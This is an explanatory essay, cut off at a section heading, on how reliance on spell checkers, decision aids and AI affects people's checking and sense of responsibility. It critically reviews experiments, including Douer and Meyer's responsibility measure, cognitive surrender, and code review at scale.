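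*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving vehicles. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a vehicle. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the situation to take back control. The article draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished legal and moral responsibility from a sense of responsibility that involves thinking critically and considering the consequences of one's actions in advance. A driver who accepts liability but stops watching the road has lost some of that sense of responsibility, while remaining legally and morally responsible.

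This defence cannot be tested if it counts paying attention as part of a sense of responsibility, because people who pay less attention would then have less of that sense by definition. The loop is a claim about cause and effect only if feeling that one ought to pay attention is separate from doing so. The two can be separate, as when a driver looks at her phone while feeling that she ought to watch the road.

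Supporters of the loop could also argue that what people say about themselves is unreliable, but they would then have to discount some of their own evidence. Aviation Today describes airline pilots in a simulator who received a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they had heard beforehand about five other signs of fire that they could check. They later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. If pilots' stated standards differ so much from their conduct, students in the circuit-board experiment who said they felt responsible may not have behaved as if they did. But the correlations of .44 and .66 in the flight simulation also rest on what students said about themselves, so the same doubt applies to them.

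The narrower claim, that an aid makes people feel less obliged to check, remains plausible and has some support. It is also compatible with much of the spell-checker argument, because that argument is about who is responsible for the result. There is much less evidence for the broader claim, that reliance makes people feel less answerable for the outcome. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) says only that accountability could erode if computer systems diminish a user's sense of moral agency and responsibility.

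If people's sense of duty to look controls how much they check, strengthening it should make them check more. Researchers can test this by assigning responsibility to some participants and not to others. Radiologists who are asked whether they accept responsibility for their reports will probably say yes, so a hospital would learn more by asking them whose job it is to search the parts of a scan that the software left unmarked.

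## The case that reliance shrinks a person's real share in the decision

A person can feel responsible for a decision, and even feel a duty to check it, while her causal share in it is small. Douer and Meyer argue that this is normal for someone who works with a system that has much better information than she does. They repeat an example from Horowitz and Scharre, two writers on autonomous weapons, of an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button every time a light comes on. Each press authorises a weapon to fire, so a human formally makes every decision. But the operator has no information of her own, and anyone who knew when the light came on would also know when she pressed the button.

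The argument applies even if the operator watches the light with complete attention and lies awake over every shot.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a number. They use entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone has to guess whether a recruiter will invite an applicant. If she invites everybody, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. If she invites half the applicants, and the guesser knows nothing else, the guess is as uncertain as a coin toss and the entropy is 1 bit. If she invites one in ten, the guesser can bet on a rejection and will usually be right, so the entropy is only 0.47 bits. To calculate it, one takes the probability *p* of each possible choice and adds up:

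H(X) = Σ *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

Now suppose the guesser also sees what the recruiter's software recommended. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y), where X is the person's choice and Y is the aid's output. Her share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the choice and the output. (The paper on Douer and Meyer's experiments has H(X) in place of H(Y) at the end of the numerator. This is a misprint, and the 2018 paper has the correct version.)

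Suppose the software recommends half the applicants and the recruiter follows it in 90% of cases, whether it recommends an applicant or not. She also invites half of them, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who sees the recommendation can predict her choice with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her share is 0.47. If she follows the software in 99% of cases, her share is 0.08. If her choices are unrelated to the recommendations, the two agree half the time and her share is 1.

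A recruiter who departs from the software's recommendation in 10% of cases has a share higher than 0.10, because a guesser who knows how often she departs still doesn't know when she will. A recruiter who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would have a share of zero, because the recommendation would determine her choice just as completely as if she always followed it.

The formula assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time. A trainee who is still learning when to overrule the software has no fixed share, and Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating it at different times to see whether it stabilizes.

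### How ability affects the share

The model also predicts what share a person would have if she made the best possible use of her own information and the system's. That share depends largely on how well she and the system can each distinguish two kinds of case. In a factory, for example, defective parts might tend to be longer than good ones, with some overlap. An inspector's sensitivity is the difference between the average lengths she perceives for the two kinds, measured in standard deviations. At zero, she can't tell them apart. If her threshold for calling a part defective is neutral, she is right about 69% of the time at a sensitivity of 1 and about 87% of the time at 2.3.

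Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, the human share falls as the system's sensitivity rises and grows as the person's sensitivity does. In their numerical example, the share is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40–60% if both are very sensitive but 60–80% if neither is, because a poor aid gives even a poor inspector little reason to change her mind.

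How much a person should rely on a system also depends on their priorities. An inspector who mainly wants to avoid shipping defects should rely less on a system whose designers set it to avoid waste, even if it can tell good parts from defective ones much better than she can. Her share of the decision will then be larger than the difference in ability would suggest.

The model has an awkward implication for rules about human control. An operator has the same share in the decision whether a weapon fires only if she approves or fires unless she intervenes, provided she has the same information and makes the same choices in both cases. But the model doesn't account for time, and an operator with three seconds to intervene may not make the choice she would have made if the weapon had waited for her approval.

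### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were longer on average. A small square turned red if the system classified the item as defective and green if intact. The student then accepted or rejected the item. Two in five items were defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

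In the first experiment, 30 of the 60 students saw rectangles that gave them a sensitivity of 1, and the other 30 saw rectangles that gave them 2.3. Everyone used a weak system with a sensitivity of 1 and a strong one with a sensitivity of 2.3. They judged 100 items with each system, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

In the second experiment, 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two strong systems. One had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other had a very cautious threshold, so it missed almost no defects but was right only about half the time when it showed red.

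For each condition, the researchers calculated the share a perfectly rational person would have (theoretical responsibility) and the share the students actually had (measured responsibility). They also asked students to rate statements about their own contribution, such as whether they had relied more on the system than on their own ability. They scored the answers so that a higher number means a larger perceived contribution (subjective responsibility).

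| Students' sensitivity | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Subjective rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Strong, cautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

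The model correctly predicted the direction of every difference it was meant to explain. Students had a smaller share with the strong system than with the weak one, and better judges had a larger share with either system. The prediction about priorities also held. In the second experiment, students' share was about twice as large when the strong system had the cautious threshold.

Across the six conditions, the theoretical and measured shares have a correlation of .98, so the model ordered the conditions well. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the model got the sizes of the shares right. The theoretical shares range from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares range only from 43% to 85%.

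The largest errors occurred when students who were poor at the task used a strong system with a suitable threshold. Their share should have been 12%, but it was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. If they had ignored the system, their share would have been about 94%, so they relied on it a good deal, but less than they should have.

In both experiments, these students and the system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the 2.3 the system reached alone. With a neutral threshold, that is the difference between about 84 and 87 correct decisions in 100. The students would have done better to reject every item marked red and accept every item marked green. An employer who urges staff to "take more responsibility", in the sense of having a larger causal share, may therefore get worse decisions.

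Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's, but the ratings suggest that this is only partly right. In the second experiment, students rated the strong system with the suitable threshold 5.9 out of 7 on average for its ability to tell items apart, and themselves 4.1. They knew the system was better, but may not have realised by how much. The instructions might also have encouraged them to keep using their own eyes, by presenting the task as a comparison of two systems the factory was thinking of buying.

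The same waste can occur in less artificial tasks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses one in which a flickering face was one of the useful cues. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information that could improve a decision, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, less than half of what they would have contained if people had copied the AI.

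Across the six conditions, the students' ratings of their contribution had a correlation of .94 with their measured shares. Douer and Meyer take this to mean that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. In their further analysis, however, the ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on their measured share. This suggests a less direct explanation, since a student could give a sensible answer by reasoning that such a good system must have done most of the work.

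These ratings also don't show whether the students felt that the decisions were theirs. A separate statement came closer to measuring this: "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process". Students with a sensitivity of 1 rated their agreement at 4.3 on average when they used the strong system, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Answers to different questions aren't directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if some people thought that a human could contribute little and remain responsible. Agreement still depended on the system, however, and averaged 5.9 when students used the weak one.

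### A careful checker with a small share

Suppose a doctor judges 10,000 scans, half of which show a disease. She and a diagnostic aid are each right 99% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. She examines every scan thoroughly and never looks at the aid's output. Her share is only about 0.14, though one might expect it to be 1.

This happens because two accurate judges usually agree. The doctor and the aid reach the same answer in 9,802 cases, so someone who knows the aid's output can predict hers with 98% confidence. If the hospital replaced the aid with one that was right only 80% of the time, her share would rise to about 0.73, even though her work would stay the same.

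The table compares her with four other doctors who have the more accurate aid. It is wrong about 100 of the 10,000 scans.

| How the doctor decides | Decisions that differ from the aid's | Aid's errors avoided, of 100 | Accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Judges every scan and never looks at the aid | 198 | 99 | 99% | 0.14 |
| Judges every scan, then resolves every disagreement with the aid correctly | 99 | 99 | 99.99% | 0.08 |
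| Follows the aid but presses the wrong button at random in about 2% of cases | 198 | 2 | 97% | 0.14 |
| Tosses a coin | 5,000 | 50 | 50% | 1 |

This measure of a doctor's share in the decision does not show how conscientious she was. The doctor who compares her judgement with the aid's and resolves each disagreement makes by far the best decisions, yet her share is smaller than that of a doctor who ignores the aid. A clumsy colleague who examines nothing has the same share as she does. A doctor who decides by tossing a coin has the largest share of all, because the aid's output doesn't help predict how the coin will land.

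A person who lets an aid settle every decision has a share of zero by definition, but a small share doesn't prove that the person relied on the aid. A trainee lawyer who refuses to use a research tool and looks up the cases by hand will still have a small share if he finds the cases the tool would have found.

"Causal" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the formula measures. The aid had no influence on the doctor who never looked at it, but her share is small because the aid could have replaced her in almost every case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) comes close to this reading when it explains that at a share of zero the same outcomes would occur without human involvement.

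### Why count only the unique contribution

Douer and Meyer designed the measure mainly for people who plan systems, and for them it makes sense to ask what a person adds. If a hospital with the accurate aid employed the doctor who never looks at it, she would change 198 decisions, 99 for the better and 99 for the worse, and total errors would stay at 100. She would get the top score on a measure of diligence, even though the hospital gained nothing in accuracy. The hospital would learn more from the doctor in the third row, whose small share consists entirely of corrections. To tell the two doctors apart, it needs to know both how large each one's share was and whether the changes were improvements.

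*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the AI's contribution, measuring what it adds to what a person already knows. An AI that is very accurate by itself may add almost nothing for an expert who already has the same information, but that would not make the AI careless. Unlike Douer and Meyer's measure, this one depends on whether decisions improve, so an AI could not raise its score by being unpredictable.

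Measuring unique contribution can also show when human involvement is only a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Douer and Meyer expect organisations to comply by adding a person who bases her decisions largely on the system's information. A bank could then truthfully state that a human decided every loan application, although her share was close to zero. They also warn that people who correctly sense that they make little difference may interfere more than they should or lose the motivation to act when they need to. Their experiments did not test either reaction.

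Their other concern is unfair blame. An operator may be held responsible for a failure to which she contributed very little. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Philosophers call the wider problem a responsibility gap. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy where the control room received an alert that a container was empty and needed cleaning. The shift manager had filled it with milk half an hour earlier but was away on another task. When researchers asked staff how responsible the operator was in situations like this, the operator's own assessment differed greatly from everyone else's. A production worker considered control-room operators fully responsible for such mistakes, which stop production and make more work for people like him.

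Someone might reply that the weapon operator is plainly a cause of the shot, because the weapon would not have fired if she had not pressed the button. One formal account of responsibility takes this approach and gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her action decisive. In a 3–2 committee vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1, since any of them could have changed the result. In a 5–0 vote, two others would have to switch before one member's vote became decisive, so each member has a responsibility of 1/3. The operator's press is already decisive, so her responsibility is 1 for every shot.

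Douer and Meyer reject this measure for their purpose because it concerns a known set of actions with a known outcome, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases. They also point out that people and machines usually depend on each other's work, unlike voters who can stand in for one another. These are good reasons for a designer to prefer their measure, but they don't show that the operator had no real part in any particular shot. If she really could have refused, a court might reasonably care more about that than about how predictable she was.

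*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far one agent's movement reduces another's options. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path leaves her fewer ways to avoid a collision, so it bears some causal responsibility for where she goes. If this measure were extended to advice, a recruiter would keep her full share of responsibility however closely she followed a ranking, because the ranking removes none of her options. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares an action with an alternative the person could have taken, and includes the cost of the decision. This comes closer to addressing whether the recruiter should have checked the ranking.

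None of these measures transfers easily to open-ended work. George and colleagues note that the more general formal methods need so much computation that they suit only fairly simple cases with few actions and states. They would suit a recruiter's yes-or-no decision but not a legal brief. For AI-assisted text, *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes measuring a person's share as the fraction of the information in the finished text that is shared with their input. A lawyer who supplies a detailed argument would normally have a larger share than one who types a single sentence. But this counts only the input, so a lawyer would get no credit for looking up every citation afterwards.

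### Judging a single decision

An average share can't show who contributed what to a particular accident. In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer therefore look at a single event and consider separately how much of the information came from the person and how reasonable her choice was.

In their example, a system with a sensitivity of 2.0 raises an alert, and a person with a sensitivity of 1.5 has to decide whether it is genuine. The probability that it is genuine would be 72% based on the alert alone and 1% based on her own observation alone. She combines the two correctly, gets 8%, and dismisses the alert, which turns out to be genuine.

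Her share of the information comes from comparing the combined estimate with the estimates each source would have given alone. It is 79%, although the system is generally the better judge. Her choice also gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, even though it turned out badly, because dismissing the alert had a much better expected result than accepting it.

Douer and Meyer suggest applying this analysis to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends partly on how often such warnings were false and how well employees could detect fraud without them. Dismissing a warning would be easier to defend if 99 of every 100 were false than if most were right.

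Separating reasonableness from contribution is an improvement, but it still doesn't measure checking. The reasonableness score takes the person's information as given. A doctor who never opens a scan and follows an aid that is right 99% of the time makes a reasonable choice on the information she has. The score doesn't address the more difficult question of whether she should have obtained more.

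A hospital still needs conflict trials to find out whether its doctors check the aid's advice. The doctor who examined every scan and the colleague who followed the aid but sometimes pressed the wrong button both had a share of 0.14, and conflict trials would tell them apart.

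## Do people stop checking when a tool is usually right?

Conflict trials are easy to build for a spell checker. A researcher can write a letter that contains some errors the software misses and some correct phrases it flags, then see what people change. Experiments of this kind, with spell checkers and more recently with AI, suggest that people with an aid usually keep checking but catch fewer errors. This happens for various reasons, not all of which are complacency.

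### What good writers miss

In 2005, Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Word 2003, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 and off for the other 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. The researchers used test scores to divide the students into stronger and weaker writers, and expected the software to mislead mainly the weaker ones.

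Students left fewer of the errors the checker flagged when it was on, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger. But its false alarms misled both groups about equally, and students spoiled correct text by following them. The checker also missed some errors. The stronger writers found many more of these than the weaker writers did when it was off, but when it was on, they left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers.

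This suggests that skill may not protect people from relying on a tool too much. Equally able students found more errors like "role-out" when the software was off, so the stronger writers were capable of finding them. With the checker on, they seem to have read the words it left unmarked less carefully, much as students in Skitka's flight simulation watched their gauges less well when they had a monitoring aid.

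However, the checker was not usually right about this letter. It flagged only half of the real errors, and half of its flags were wrong. The students could not have known this in advance, and presumably read the letter like any other document. Skimming the unmarked words may be sensible in an email that probably has no hidden errors, but work badly in a letter with five of them. The experiment shows that students checked less effectively with the software on. Nobody calculated the optimal rate of checking, so we can't tell whether they were complacent.

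Galletta and colleagues described these writers as abdicating their responsibility to the software, but they counted errors and did not measure whether the writers felt responsible. One student might have left "role-out" in the letter because she thought spelling was now the software's job. Another might have felt fully responsible for the letter but assumed that a page without wavy lines had no errors, and she would have had the same score.

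The word "abdicate" matters because missed errors alone don't count against the spell-checker argument. If readers take the word as a finding, the experiment seems to show that the students also felt less responsible. The students were also editing a letter the researchers had given them, so they may have felt little ownership of it with or without the checker.

### Habitual use and the ability to spell

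Someone who has used a spell checker for years may also become worse at finding the errors it misses. To examine this, Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, tested the spelling of 88 native English speakers without any software. Of these, 43 said they used spell-checking tools in their daily work or studies.

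Participants listened to 50 sentences and typed the missing word in each. The program then underlined their mistakes in red, and they could click on a mistake to see the correct spelling. About five minutes later they retook the test. Wei and Nishimoto calculated each participant's "awareness" as the share of first-test errors they clicked on and corrected in the second test, then split the participants into two groups at the median awareness score.

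| Average errors in the second test, out of 50 | Uses spell checkers | Does not use them |
|---|---|---|
| High awareness | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Low awareness | 7.74 | 3.00 |

Tool users with low awareness spelled much worse than everyone else. They made 7.74 errors, compared with 3.00 for low-awareness people who didn't use the tool. Among people with high awareness, the difference between users and non-users was small enough to be due to chance. The abstract compares the 7.74 errors with the 1.70 made by high-awareness users, but both of those groups used the tool, so that gap reflects a difference in awareness.

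Wei and Nishimoto suggest that low-awareness users accept corrections passively, without learning why they are right. The evidence for this is weak. The interaction between awareness and tool use had a *p*-value of .050, right at the conventional limit for significance. More importantly, nobody assigned participants to use or avoid spell checkers, so poor spellers may have been more likely to adopt them.

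Wei and Nishimoto reply that they controlled for performance on the first test, and that if poor spellers were just choosing the tool, users should also do worse in the high-awareness group. Neither reply is convincing. The interaction test has 84 degrees of freedom, the number expected for 88 people in four groups with no other variable in the analysis, so it doesn't seem to have adjusted for the first test. People with high awareness made so few errors in the second test that a difference between users and non-users would have been hard to see. The awareness measure also depends partly on second-test performance, so people who scored low on it were bound to have more errors left.

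The study also has more direct evidence on whether people look at their errors. People in the low-awareness group clicked on only 19% of their marked mistakes, compared with 98% in the high-awareness group. The low-awareness group included 53% of spell-checker users and 47% of non-users. A sample of 88 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but this gives little reason to think that habitual users had stopped caring about their errors.

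### Wanting help and being willing to watch

A person can want a machine to take over some of her work and still intend to keep an eye on it. Merritt and colleagues tested their ten-statement questionnaire on 475 people online and found that these attitudes are largely separate. The statements formed two scales, "alleviating workload" (e.g. "Automation should be used to ease people's workload") and "monitoring" (e.g. "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time"). The correlation between the scales was only .14, so how much someone wanted help from automation barely predicted whether she thought it needed watching.

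The researchers then asked people to imagine that they were very busy and using automation, for example riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. Participants rated how often they would monitor it, from "never" to "constantly". Only the monitoring scale predicted these answers, with a correlation of −.38. For the workload scale the correlation was −.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero. (The paper contradicts itself about what the negative sign means. Its results section describes people with high monitoring scores as less complacent, but its discussion says that they were less inclined to monitor. The discussion must be right, because agreeing that monitoring is a waste of time raises the score.)

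These results support the claim that people can rely on a tool without becoming complacent, at least in their attitudes. A recruit who is keen to hand over tedious tasks will not necessarily neglect to supervise the software. But the behaviour was hypothetical, and people who say that monitoring is a waste of time will naturally also say that they would do less of it. Testing whether the scale predicts where people look during a real task would be more informative, and Merritt and colleagues recommend doing this with eye tracking.

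With the reverse scoring undone, participants' agreement averaged about 4.0 out of 5 for the statement that they should pay attention to an aid's performance, but only about 3.3 for the statement that they were likely to watch automation carefully for errors even when they had a lot to do. Many people seem to accept that they should monitor an aid without being confident that they would do so when busy.

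### When correcting the AI takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when disagreeing with an AI means extra work. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong.

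The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to type the correct figure when they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were incorrect and three were correct.

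Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong suggestions, a result the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites in its discussion of automation bias with new AI tools. But these participants also rejected fewer of the right suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who didn't have to type anything, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for other variables.

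Participants in this experiment had to type a replacement figure only after they had read the table and decided that the suggested figure was wrong. Some may have noticed an error and pressed "correct" to save themselves the trouble. Others may have had a vague doubt but no better figure to offer, so they accepted the suggestion. Such doubts are sometimes mistaken, which would explain why the requirement also made participants less likely to change correct figures. An employer who wants staff to report more of an AI's errors could let them flag a doubt without having to fix it, but should expect more false alarms.

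Participants were still looking at the tables. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 on tables with right ones. They caught 82% of the errors in how a figure was written, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a number from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Someone who reads the whole table but misapplies a rule has not been complacent, and better training would help her more than extra diligence.

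The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on what participants did later. If people adjust their checking to an aid's record, three errors in a row should have made them more careful. But participants who didn't recognise the early errors had no reason to change their opinion of the AI. The comparison also can't show how people respond to an aid that is usually right, because the AI was right about six of the ten tables in one condition and three in the other.

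Attitudes to AI made more difference. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. They did not assign the attitudes, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways.

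The experiment's design also favoured suspicious participants. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, a participant who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%, while one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. In an invented example that follows the pattern of the results, a sceptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 15%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be slightly more accurate, with 72% against 71%. If the AI were wrong only once in 20 cases, the enthusiast would be well ahead, with 84% against 75%. A company that recruited sceptics to review a very accurate AI's suggestions might therefore get worse results, unless missed errors did it much more harm than false alarms.

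### Offloading and cognitive surrender

Beck and colleagues showed every participant a suggestion. Outside experiments, people often choose whether to ask an AI, and they may use it for one step of a problem or for the whole answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading from what they call "cognitive surrender". Offloading means strategically handing a discrete task to a tool, such as using a calculator for a sum. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and no longer works out her own.

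A recruiter who uses software to confirm that each applicant holds a driving licence, then judges the rest of the application herself, has offloaded part of the task. If she accepts the software's ranking of the applicants without forming any view of them, she has surrendered the judgement. The difference is that when she offloads, she decides which part of the work the software should do and keeps thinking about the rest. Offloading doesn't depend on checking the output, since hardly anyone checks a calculator.

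Shaw and Nave tested for surrender in three experiments with 1,372 participants, who solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others. Participants with access consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and about 31% when it was set to answer incorrectly. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

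That 80% overstates the harm. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed bad advice would probably have failed anyway. The fall from 46% to 31% in puzzles solved is a better measure. Participants solved about a third fewer puzzles with faulty advice than they would have without it.

Whether access to the chatbot helps overall depends on how often it is right. If the scores of 71% and 31% held regardless of its record, access would raise people's average score as long as the chatbot was right about more than 37.5% of puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would average 69%, compared with 46% without it. Copying every answer would give them 95%. Shaw accepts that surrender can be beneficial. He told Dolan that what matters is calibration, by which he means knowing when AI is helping a person think and when it is doing the thinking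 for her.

The results also don't clearly distinguish surrender from a deliberate choice to rely on the chatbot. Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the way people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's. The same pattern would appear if a participant had found chatbots good at puzzles and decided to copy the answer to save effort, or if she read the chatbot's reasoning carefully and found it persuasive. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to record what people did between reading the answer and submitting it.

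Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or scored higher on reasoning ability were less likely to. In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, perhaps because only the best 10% could earn it. The feedback may also have mattered more than the money, since participants learned from it when the chatbot had been wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

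In Shaw and Nave's definition, a user who surrenders adopts the AI's judgement as her own, so she does not disown the answer. Their participants were more confident in their answers after using the chatbot, even when it was wrong. Being confident in an answer is different from taking responsibility for it, but someone who surrenders in this sense might accept full blame for an answer she never examined. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026), a blog post for software engineers, describes offloading as "delegating to the AI and still owning the answer". This makes ownership part of the difference between offloading and surrender, and implies that people who surrender no longer own the answer. Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test that.

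### Reviewing code when there is much more of it

Participants in the experiments had little to do except judge what was in front of them. Software companies show what can happen when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

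The company roughly reached the target in April 2026. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
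| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Despite these percentages, people were doing at least as much careful reviewing as before, but there was far more code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the "before" figures describe early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

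Excessive trust in AI is not the most likely explanation. If reviewers had relaxed because they thought AI wrote good code, they should have paid less attention to pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. The company also decided to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review doesn't necessarily mean that someone neglected it.

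It is harder to say whether the company now checks too little. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix shortly after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. The company could have been reviewing more than necessary before. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied the AI label more often to safer changes. An approval without a comment is also ambiguous, since a reviewer may read every line and have nothing to add. Conflict trials would help here too. The company could add known bugs to a sample of pull requests and count how many its human and automated reviewers let through.

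In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with about 1,200 answers on this subject, 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments on a pull request are valid. Even if they all told the truth, this doesn't contradict the company's records, because checking the comments protects a developer against false alarms but doesn't help her find a bug the AI missed. Such a bug is the same kind of error as the "role-out" that good writers missed when their spell checker was on.

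## Does making people responsible change how they check?

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to make people check automated aids more carefully by giving them more responsibility. Some told participants they would have to justify their performance. Others told them that they had to verify the aid's instructions, or that the decision was legally theirs.

None of these methods directly changes how responsible a person feels. If an instruction doesn't get her to check, she may not have felt any more responsible, or she may have felt more responsible and still not checked. If she does check, it may be only because she expected to be questioned.

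### Having to justify one's performance

Early results were encouraging. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. But they may have felt accountable because they believed what the researchers told them, or they may have felt that way anyway. Only in the first case would the result show that people can be made to feel accountable.

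Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to the idea in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), which also used flight simulations. Kupfer and colleagues write that people who were made responsible beforehand for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the aid's recommendations more and made significantly better decisions. According to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, accountability reduced both omission and commission errors.

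It probably matters that these participants had to answer for accuracy or for everything they did, because in both cases failing to notice a gauge would count against them. A student who had to answer only for keeping her aircraft on course would have had good reason to focus on the target and leave the gauges to the aid.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 students to do a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Accountability may therefore help people cope with a poor aid, but whether it would keep them checking a good one is less clear. People who check an aid that is wrong 40% of the time soon find errors,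 whereas those who check a very accurate aid may go days without finding any.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

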